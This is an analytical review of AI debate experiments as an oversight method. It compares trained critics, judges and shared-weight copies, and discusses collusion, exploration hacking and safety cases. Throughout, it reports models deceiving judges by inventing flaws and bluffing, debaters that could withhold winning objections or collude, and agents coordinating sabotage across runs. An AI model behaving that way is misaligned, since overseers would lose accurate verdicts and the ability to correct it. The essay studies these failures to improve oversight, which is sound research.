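The two experiments disagree partly because they compare the judge with different baselines. In both, the critic learned to exaggerate and to attack correct solutions. The DeepMind study compares its judge with one that a lone proposer had learned to fool, and found the judge trained with debate more reliable. The researchers in the Qwen experiment emphasise that their judge got worse during training. They also measured accuracy, which penalises a harsh judge more than MCC does. In the invented example above, replacing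 the original judge with the harsh one cuts accuracy from 84% to 49%, but a proposer could still learn from the harsh judge's verdicts.

DeepMind's judge held up for a long time on either reading. To explain the remaining difference, Kenton and colleagues point first to the difficulty of the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and they think the other team therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

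Easy problems are poor training for a critic. If the proposer solves a problem in every attempt, the critic can increase its reward on that problem only by misleading the judge. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that always led the judge to the right verdict would win 5% of the time, and it could win more often only through deception. If 75% are correct, roughly where DeepMind's proposer levelled off, the critic could win 25% of the time by finding real errors, five times as often as in the first case, though it could still gain more by misleading the judge.

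Short reasoning probably made this worse. Checking a solution to a hard problem can take thousands of tokens, while declaring it incomplete takes a few. Limiting a critic to 768 reasoning tokens means it will find fewer real errors, and pushes it towards objections that need no checking. DeepMind's critic, by contrast, had unlimited private reasoning but could say very little.

The judges also differed. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, whereas Flash Lite could reason at length about each solution and gave eight verdicts. Flash Lite also had instructions to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution. Both experiments suggest that a judge's strength matters. The Qwen judge deteriorated more slowly than the Llama judge, and DeepMind's critic started bluffing after the researchers weakened its judge.

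Of these explanations, the word limit has the most direct evidence. Even with harder problems, stronger models and full-length private reasoning, the critic in DeepMind's preliminary runs overwhelmed the judge until the limit was in place. But the limit may not have been enough by itself, since the critic successfully bluffed the weakened judge under the same limit. Rerunning the Qwen experiment with short critiques and longer private reasoning would test this for a few hundred dollars per run.

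Both experiments show that a proposer can improve while its critic misbehaves. This is encouraging if developers intend to discard the critic after training, but less so if they also want to rely on the debate later, for instance to check the finished model's work, because the same weights would have learned to mislead the judge.

### A trained debate with separate copies

For another 2026 experiment, reported in the AAAI symposium paper *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained a separate copy of one small Llama model for each role. They used QuALITY questions and a format called prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks the claim that an answer is correct into smaller claims, an estimator gives each a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to pursue further. The format is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error where nobody can find it. Unlike in the hidden-text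 debates, the estimator could read the story, and larger commercial models checked the final claims.

The model learned very little. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and the prover barely moved away from the original model. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that general. The main model had only one billion parameters, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The researchers updated the prover every fifth iteration in runs of up to 100, so it had at most about 20 updates. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, but the eight-billion one took four days to complete 120 iterations. Because the prover hardly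 changed, the experiment can't show where debate training leads, and is mainly a reminder that the models must first be able to play the debate game.

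## Whether the gains depend on shared weights

Nearly all the experiments so far had copies of one model debate each other, mainly because copies are equally strong. The results therefore don't show whether it matters that the debaters are copies. Two different models of equal strength might help the judge more, since each could notice errors that the other overlooks, but they might also help less or make no difference. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had different models debate each other instead.

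### Who debated and who judged

The table gives the change in judge accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge reads a debate instead of answering alone or hearing a consultant. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Debaters | Same weights? | Judge | Change from no help | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Two people | No | People | – | +10 |
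| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | People | – | −2 |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained | Yes | Claude 2, trained as a judge (same base model) | +11 | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | GPT-4-Turbo (same model) | +28 | +22 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | People | +28 | +10 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, hidden text | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Yes | Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model), Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemma 7B (same developer), GPT-3.5 (unrelated) | Gain for three of four judges | Gain |
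| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, closed tasks | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Yes | The same four judges | Gain for one judge, loss for two | Gain |
| George and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini, trained (same developer) | +6 or +7 | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained | Yes | GPT-4-Turbo, trained (unrelated) | – | +9 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | People | +16 | +9 |
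| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Several models (mostly unrelated) | −25 to +6 | – |
| Elasky and colleagues | One model in each of eight pairings | Yes | A smaller or older model (same developer) | −5 to +19 | 0 to +16 |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Qwen3.6-35B (unrelated) | – | – |
| Qwen experiment | Qwen3-30B, trained | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B (unrelated) or Qwen3-30B (same model) | – | – |
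| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (same family) | +2 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | No | GPT-4o mini (same family as GPT-4o) and Gemma-3-4B (unrelated) | +33 | −7 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | No | GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B (both unrelated) | +26 | −8 |

A few rows use other measures. Elasky and colleagues' figures are macro-F1 scores. DeepMind's +2 for 2026 is the rise in the proposer's peak accuracy over training without a critic. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with double consultancy, which is harder to beat than a single consultant.

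The tasks, judges and baselines differ too much to rank the gains, but shared weights are not enough to make debate useful, since the results with copies range from large gains to large losses. Shared weights also aren't necessary for an opponent to be useful, because Michael and colleagues' human debaters gave judges a ten-point advantage over consultancy. These results don't establish whether a mixed pair of models would do better than two copies.

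### What a clean test would need

A clean test would take two models, X and Y, and run four debates on each question in front of the same judge. X would debate its own copy, and Y would debate its own copy. X and Y would then debate each other twice, so that each defends the correct answer once. If a(X, Y) is the judge's average accuracy in the two mixed debates, the effect of using different models is

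d = a(X, Y) − [a(X, X) + a(Y, Y)] / 2.

A positive d means that mixed pairs help the judge more. In both halves of the subtraction, each model defends correct and wrong answers equally often, so differences in how well the models argue for either kind of answer mostly cancel.

The effects of a difference in strength between X and Y cancel out in the average only if the difference is small. Suppose X is 200 Elo points stronger than Y, and each has a 100-point advantage when defending the correct answer. The judge is right 64% of the time when either model debates its own copy. In debates between X and Y, the judge is right 85% of the time when X defends the correct answer but only 36% when Y does, which averages to about 60%. An experimenter might conclude that shared weights help, although the whole gap between 64% and 60% comes from the mismatch in strength.

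A judge biased toward X's writing would distort the result in the same way, so the judge should be unrelated to both models and should not have been trained on debates from only one of them.

The test would also need many questions. With 400 questions and an accuracy of around 75%, the 95% margin of error on d would be about four points either way, or somewhat less if verdicts on the same question tend to agree. Detecting a difference of two or three points reliably would take well over a thousand questions.

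None of the studies in the table ran this test. Khan and colleagues ran both cross-play and self-play debates with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but they deliberately used different questions for the two, to check that the link between persuasiveness and accuracy carried over. Any difference in accuracy between mixed and matched pairs could therefore come from the questions.

Researchers could run a version of the test with fewer resources by using separate ratings for defending correct and wrong answers. The Elo formula predicts the judge's accuracy for any pair of debaters from these ratings, but it doesn't account for errors that a model misses only when its own copy makes them. Researchers could calculate the ratings from debates between different models, run self-play debates on the same questions, and check whether the judge is less accurate in self-play than the formula predicts.

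### Different models that already disagree

Jiang and colleagues asked two models the same expert-level questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Each model then defended its original answer for five turns, so no sides were assigned, and the debates involved no hidden text.

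Different weights were not enough to make these debates useful. The gains of 33 and 26 points over no help are misleading because the debates also made the judges' choice easier. Without help, the judges chose among all the options and were right about 20% of the time. A debate narrows the choice to two answers, one of them correct, so a judge could reach 50% by guessing. The judges averaged 52% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 46% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

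The exchange itself seems to have lowered the judges' accuracy. They averaged 49% with debate and 57% when they read arguments that the two models had written without seeing each other's. A judge that always sided with the more accurate model in each pair would have scored about 65%.

These results don't show that mixed pairs are worse than copies, because Jiang and colleagues had no condition with two copies. Adding one would not be simple, since two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would presumably disagree less often than Claude and GPT-4o, and on different questions. To keep the questions the same, the researchers would have to assign one copy the answer GPT-4o gave.

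Jiang and colleagues recommend a method without fixed positions. After each exchange, both models try to identify the exact point on which they disagree, and each may then switch to the other's answer. Judge accuracy rose to 62%, and the method beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset, model pair and judge, significantly so in eight. But the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on which model switched, not on the judge.

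GPT-4o gave way most of the time, switching from a wrong answer to the correct one in 50% of its recorded moves and from the correct answer to a wrong one in 36%. With GPT-4o and Claude, the method averaged 56.5%, while Claude's initial answers alone scored 64%. So even two models with different weights may not check each other independently once they can influence each other.

### Judges related to the debaters

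A judge can also share weights with the debaters. If it prefers text generated by its own model, that preference favors neither side when both debaters are copies of it, but can determine the winner when only one is.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters in debates between different models, and speculated that judges may prefer text from any model in their own family. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, while Gemini Pro 1.0 was relatively generous to Gemma 7B, another Google model.

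On their closed tasks, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that gained significantly from debate, and also the only one from a different developer. An unrelated judge might gain more because it makes different mistakes from the debaters. But there was only one such judge and the result was weak, so this could easily be chance.

Favouritism is also hard to detect from accuracy alone. In Jiang and colleagues' debates on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o mini judged correctly 34.7% of the time, close to the 36.4% it would have scored by always siding with GPT-4o. It scored even lower, 32.6%, when it judged GLM-4.6 against Kimi K2 Thinking, neither of which is related to it, so the first score may not reflect favouritism.

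Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. On most types of question, the five models they tested declared ties less often than they gave neutral answers when asked directly.

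The researchers then changed which model debated while keeping the judge the same. The share of ties hardly changed, and depended mainly on the judge. Radharapu and colleagues consider this compatible with earlier findings that models prefer their own text, but the result is weak evidence for such a preference, because a judge that treated its own copies differently might declare more or fewer ties when they debate. The study also can't show whether shared weights make a judge more accurate, because its questions have no agreed answers.

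Similarity between the models also limits DeepMind's 2026 training result. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data. They warn that debate might fail in different ways if the judge were a human, or a trusted weak model overseeing a much stronger one. They also suggest that developers may well use the previous generation of a model to judge the next, which would make the similarity realistic.

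### Separate critics during training

Another of DeepMind's results seems to favour shared weights. In preliminary runs, the researchers replaced the critic, which is normally the same network as the proposer, with a frozen model accessed through an API. These runs did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is essential to train the critic along with the proposer.

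Replacing the critic removed both the shared weights and the critic's training, so either change could explain the result. The lack of training is the more likely cause, because a frozen critic and a frozen judge act together like one fixed judge. If the critic regularly misses some kind of error, the proposer can learn to exploit this, and the critic never adapts. A critic with different weights that kept learning might have worked well. Kenton and colleagues report these runs only briefly and without figures, so it is unclear how strong the frozen critics were compared with the proposer.

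Sharing weights could also hinder learning, because training the critic changes the proposer and the two roles may interfere with each other. This may be partly why the researchers had to lower the learning rate for debate. Two separate networks would avoid the interference but take twice as much memory. But practice at finding errors might make the model better at solving problems, and separate networks would lose that benefit.

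Two further runs would help distinguish these effects. In one, the critic would start as a copy of the proposer but have its own weights from then on. Comparing this with the usual setup would show whether the roles interfere. The other run would test for shared blind spots by using a different model of similar strength as the critic, also trained throughout. Guan and Hou trained separate copies for the two roles, but their models learned too little for the results to be informative, and they had no run with a single shared network.

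### How often different models make the same mistakes

A critic from another developer is useful against shared blind spots only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy:

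similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A simplified version of the measure counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. If they agree on 79% instead, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 19.5% of questions, more than twice as many as with independent errors. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that favour the same wrong answer count as more similar than two that favour different ones.

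Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, critics from other developers will become less and less independent. They also found that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after accounting for accuracy, so the problem of self-preference extends to models that share no weights with the judge.

The study measured the answers that models give when asked directly, and did not test debate. A model that gives a wrong answer may still find the error when prompted to look for one. DeepMind's critic, which was the same network as the proposer, did this when it showed that no real numbers could produce the minimum the proposer had claimed.

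### What a shared blind spot could cost

An example with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. A proposer gives 30 wrong answers. The judge rejects a wrong answer 90% of the time if the critic names the flaw and 40% otherwise. A critic that is a copy of the proposer spots half of the flaws, while a different model that is equally good at mathematics spots 80%.

| Critic | Flaws named | Rejected with the flaw named | Rejected without it | Total rejected |
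|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Copy of the proposer | 15 | 13.5 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Different model | 24 | 21.6 | 2.4 | 24 |

The copy still helps, raising the number of rejections from 12 to 19.5. Without the blind spot, there would be 4.5 more. If the verdicts serve as rewards, the proposer gets rewarded for the wrong answers that the blind spot lets through and may learn to repeat them.

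A different model may also disagree more often when the proposer is right. Suppose there are also 70 correct answers, and a false objection raises the chance that the judge rejects a correct answer from 10% to 30%. If the different model raises 20 false objections and the copy raises five, the judge will reject three more correct answers on average with the different model. That offsets much of the benefit, so a fair comparison has to count both kinds of error.

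Assigning sides to the copies reduces the effect of a blind spot they share, because the experimenters supply the disagreement. A copy assigned the correct answer only has to find support for it, without first having to discover, as a critic does, that another answer is wrong. Knowing the correct answer also makes it easier to find errors in the opposing argument.

If this knowledge lets the copy in the illustration name 70% of the flaws instead of 50%, the judge rejects 22.5 of the wrong answers. If the different model still names 80%, its lead shrinks from 4.5 rejections to 1.5.

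The blind spot may not disappear completely, because a copy can know which answer to defend and still miss the decisive passage or step. In Arnesen and colleagues' trained debates, the judge was right much less often on questions the debater would have answered wrongly itself. Some of this drop must come from those questions being harder. Repeating the debates with a different model defending the correct answer would show how much comes from shared weights.

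In most of the studies in the table that used copies, the experimenters assigned the sides and had to know the correct answer to make sure that one copy defended it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often two copies would miss the same error if nobody pointed them to the right answer. Using two different models is most likely to make a difference in proposer-critic debates, where the critic has to find the error by itself.

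## What stops two copies from colluding

The main protection against collusion is the way debate divides the reward. Collusion, in which the copies are not trying to win, differs from a shared blind spot, which they may have even when both are trying to win.

### Why a constant sum leaves nothing to share

In DeepMind's 2026 experiment, the proposer's reward was r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If the two copies found a way of writing that raised r from 0.6 to 0.8, the critic's reward would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. No joint strategy can raise both rewards, so a critic that maximises only its own reward has no incentive to help raise the proposer's.

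Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made zero-sum rewards part of their definition of a debate. They warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain reasons to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. For example, if both debaters earned a reward whenever both answers seemed good, neither would benefit from exposing the other's error. And if both lost reward when a debate was inconclusive, a debater with an unresolved objection would have a reason to drop it.

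Repeating a zero-sum debate doesn't give the copies a reason to collude. In many games, players who meet repeatedly can keep up cooperation that would fail in a single meeting, but Irving and colleagues point out that optimal play in a zero-sum game stays the same however often the players meet. Acting on a common signal doesn't help the copies collude either. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) notes that the equilibria such signals make possible are Nash equilibria anyway when the game is zero-sum. Copies have a great deal in common, but however well they can predict each other, they cannot both gain in a zero-sum game.

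### Two updates to one set of weights

It may seem odd that one network can compete with itself. Its total reward over both roles is always one, so training it to increase that total would change nothing. Self-play training works because it calculates a separate update for each role. In the simplest policy-gradient method, these are

g_P = E[ (r − b_P) ∇ log π_θ(s | x, proposer) ]

g_C = E[ ((1 − r) − b_C) ∇ log π_θ(c | x, s, critic) ].

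Here x is the problem, s the solution, c the critique and θ the shared weights. The gradient ∇ log π_θ is the change in the weights that would make a text more likely. Each baseline b is the average reward for attempts at the same turn. The new weights are θ + η(g_P + g_C), where η is the learning rate.

Suppose the critic writes two critiques of one solution. After a mild critique, r is 0.9 and the critic's reward is 0.1. After a sharp one, r is 0.3 and the reward is 0.7. The critic's average reward is 0.4, so the update makes the mild critique less likely and the sharp one more likely. The critic gets no credit for the proposer's success. DeepMind used its own unpublished algorithm but also rewarded each role separately.

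Because the weights are shared, the critic's update also changes the proposer. Suppose the updated model plays the proposer against a critic that still has the old weights. For a small step, the proposer's expected reward changes by about

η ( g_P · g_P + g_P · g_C ).

The first term is never negative, so the proposer's own update always pushes it towards beating the old critic. The second term can be positive or negative, depending on whether practice in one role improves or worsens play in the other. The same holds for the critic with the roles reversed. Interference between the roles can make a player worse, but neither player is rewarded for losing.

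Training can only compare critiques that the model writes. If every critique is mild and r is 0.9 each time, every reward equals the average and g_C is zero. This is not an equilibrium, because a sharp critique would earn a higher reward, but training can't reinforce sharp critiques if the model never writes one. So the constant sum means a copy would gain by not cooperating, but it doesn't guarantee that training removes the cooperation.

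### Where the argument stops applying

Kenton and colleagues did not keep the sum of the two players' rewards exactly constant. They penalised critiques and rebuttals over the word limit, and a player that failed to mark off its private reasoning correctly received −1 instead of its normal reward. Both players have an interest in avoiding these penalties. If a critique and a rebuttal both run too long and their effects on the judge cancel out, each player loses 0.1, and both would have done better to keep to the limit. This common interest seems harmless, since each penalty depends on the player's own text and the rewards add up to one again once both comply. The preference-model reward in Anthropic's early runs was riskier, since both copies could keep raising it.

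The incentive argument doesn't apply to debaters that researchers only prompted. The copies in Khan's and Carro's studies had instructions to argue for a side, but no verdict ever changed their weights. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* came a little closer by showing GPT-3.5 debaters the judge's scores, which added up to one. In some conditions it added separate random noise to the score each debater saw, so the displayed scores need not have added up to one. A score in a prompt can influence the next argument, but it can't reinforce a habit across debates. How hard such debaters compete depends on their earlier training, which is also why some of them concede.

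A model may also have aims beyond the game. Let v measure some outcome that both copies prefer, and let λ be how much they value it relative to the reward. Their utilities are then r + λv and 1 − r + λv, which add up to 1 + 2λv, so both can gain if v rises. Copies are presumably more likely than unrelated models to want the same outcome. Training still discourages collusion, because it rewards only r and 1 − r and reinforces any winning objection that the critic writes. But it can't reinforce an objection that the critic never writes, and a critic with such an aim might withhold one that would win.

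Irving and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which a debater compromises the software that runs the debate so that both players always win. The opponent could win by exposing the attempt, but the researchers are uneasy about relying on this.

But cooperation doesn't have to hurt the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a non-zero-sum format in which both debaters try to reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. Each adds points the other missed and looks for mistakes in its own claims, while a program checks their quotes. The researchers designed the format after seeing debaters misrepresent the task, overstate their confidence and repeat each other's arguments. The format may work well for prompting models that are already honest. But rewarding debaters for reducing uncertainty during training would bring back the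 problem with rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty, because nobody can measure how much a message reveals about the correct answer without knowing that answer.

### What the safeguards rule out

Most of the safeguards in these experiments protect against weaknesses in the judge or unfairness between the players.

| Safeguard | Main purpose | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | The judge hears a case for each answer | Copies cannot settle on the same answer, but one can still argue its side weakly |
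| Simultaneous turns | Neither debater has the last word | Copies cannot respond to each other within a round |
| Private reasoning | A debater can plan without showing its opponent or the judge | Researchers have more text to inspect |
| Verified quotes | Invented evidence loses its force | None if both copies leave out the same passage |
| Swapped order and sides | The judge's preference for a position and the difficulty of an answer cancel out | None |
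| Held-out judge | Tricks that work on only one judge show up | None if the decisive objection is missing from the debate |
| Cross-play between checkpoints | Researchers can see whether each role is still improving | Could reveal a critic that is unusually easy on its own copy |

Arnesen and colleagues used nearly all of these, including a random speaking order in the judge's transcript and swapped sides in their tournament.

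Reversing the order in which the debaters speak can also reveal a bad debate. In a simplified model by Kovařík and Carey, debaters take turns revealing single facts, and the judge updates its belief after each one. When both play optimally, whoever argues second gains an amount equal to the distance between the two answers. They conclude that if reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This test detects a judge that is too easily swayed by the last speaker, but it gives little evidence of whether the debaters are really opposing each other.

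Assigning each copy a side is the most direct safeguard against collusion, because it prevents the two from giving the same answer. The 2018 proposal doesn't assign sides, so both players may do this. DeepMind's critic had no answer of its own to defend, but it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, which had a similar effect. Elasky and colleagues' prompted critic had neither an assigned side nor a reward for disagreeing.

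Private reasoning helps with detection only if it reflects what the model is doing. Irving and colleagues had instead suggested letting each player see the other's earlier activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

Cross-play is the most promising way to detect collusion, but researchers have not yet used it for that purpose. Kenton and colleagues matched each proposer only with critics from nearby checkpoints, which would probably share any habit of holding back. A critic that had never trained with the proposer would be more informative. If a proposer won 60% of its debates against its own copy but only 45% against an unrelated critic of equal skill, researchers would have reason to check whether the copy was holding back.

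A shared blind spot could produce the same gap as collusion. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the critic, outside the debate, whether each solution is correct. Errors that it misses in both settings point to a blind spot. It would be more worrying if the critic recognised errors when asked but didn't raise them in the debate, though it might have lacked a convincing way to explain them. This test also assumes that the critic answers honestly when asked.

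Kovařík and Carey mention two other ways to detect collusion and other misbehaviour. One is to give human judges an exam to see whether the debate improved their understanding. The other is to hold a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, though they admit this could be even harder to judge than the original question.

### Instructions to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing collusion in a set of runs where they prompted one or both players to mislead the judge. They told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and the critic to cause a wrong verdict by inventing a flaw in a correct solution or defending an incorrect one.

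When the proposer gives a wrong answer, these two instructions direct both players to cooperate in getting it accepted. The rewards, however, favor competition, because a critic might earn 0.7 for exposing the error but only 0.1 for successfully defending the wrong solution.

The researchers first misled only the proposer, with and without an ordinary critic. They misled both players only in debates before the weakened judge.

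At first, the instructions made accuracy much lower than usual. The proposer jumped to wrong answers without explanation and sometimes revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The misled critic often missed obvious errors or conceded when the mathematics was plainly wrong.

Training then overcame the instruction to the proposer. Peak accuracy recovered to about the level of matching runs with ordinary prompts, even when both players had misleading prompts. Late in training, the proposer's behaviour became indistinguishable from normal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

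With both players misled, however, the judge performed worse than in ordinary debates. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing, and the weakened judge believed it. This looks more like judge hacking than collusion, because the fabrications that survived training hurt the proposer. The reward discouraged the critic from following its instruction to defend wrong solutions, but encouraged it to follow the other half, attacking correct ones, because a critic wins by persuading the judge to reject a correct solution.

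These runs are some evidence that a competitive reward can overcome an explicit instruction to help the opponent. They are much weaker evidence about learned collusion. Training only had to teach the model to ignore a few sentences in its prompt, and the model could still solve problems and criticise solutions. Nothing suggests that it was trying to stop training from removing the misleading behaviour. A model with a lasting aim of its own might keep the winning objections out of its samples, leaving training nothing to reinforce. Kenton and colleagues call their experiment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave learned misalignment to later work.

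### Why fewer concessions don't settle the matter

In DeepMind's ordinary debates, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, as expected from the reward. A critic that concedes gets nothing if all eight verdicts then go to the proposer, while one whose objection changes a single verdict gets 0.125. Training therefore discourages conceding whether the solution is right or wrong.

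The early concessions weren't necessarily collusive. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and at the start a little under two-thirds of the solutions were correct. A critic that followed this instruction perfectly would have conceded in most debates, which would have helped the judge. By the end, the judge no longer received these honest concessions, or any mistaken or overly agreeable ones.

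Open disagreement also doesn't prove that the critic is doing its best. It can attack a wrong solution on a trivial point and leave the real error alone. A concession can also be tactical, as when the critic in the Qwen experiment agreed first and attacked later. The relevant measure of collusion is how often the critic lets a wrong solution pass when it could have exposed the error. The overall concession rate doesn't measure this.

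### What a safety case would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer has to defend four claims:

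1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim bears most directly on collusion between debaters. Stable rewards are evidence of at most a local equilibrium, which two copies could also reach by never trying certain arguments. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that no untried strategy would do much better. The second claim is also demanding. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which sets out the format Buhl and colleagues have in mind for the safety case, counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

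The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. Among other examples, Buhl and colleagues describe a debater that withholds good counterarguments because it doesn't want humans to know about them. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the speaker says that proving convergence essentially means blocking exploration hacking. An advantage of this approach is that the developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, without defining collusion or scheming.

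Buhl and colleagues suggest several possible sources of evidence, including studies of the model's internal workings and best-of-n sampling from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debaters are missing. They also propose freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking.

If the proposer wins 60% of debates before this extra training and 35% afterwards, the critic must have found ways to win that it wasn't using before. These could be real objections that it had withheld, objections it had only just learned to find, or new tricks for exploiting the judge. Researchers would have to check the objections on problems with known answers. If the proposer's win rate stayed at 60%, the critic might still be withholding arguments. Starting the extra training from an unrelated critic would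 make the test more convincing.

DeepMind did not run this test in its experiments with a frozen proposer. It froze Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the proposer trained in debates, and it based the critic's reward on the correct answers instead of on winning.

The constant sum also doesn't guard against cooperation with the judge, which isn't competing for the reward. Buhl and colleagues expect a model to stand in for human judges in most debates, and they worry that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. One defence would be to show that the judge model can't deceive in this way, but they doubt this will work for very capable judges.

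Copies might also coordinate across separate runs after training. Suppose, as an invented example, that sabotage takes 20 bad actions, and that an agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.5%. It would make about five errors in a run, too few to succeed. But if errors from four runs could build on each other, the expected total would reach 20. The safety case therefore calls for resetting the agent and its data centre after every run, but acknowledges that instances of the same underlying system might still coordinate.

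*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it has been developed. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, that would mean looking for withheld objections throughout training, while developers can still change the rewards or replace the critic.

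Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking, and that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.
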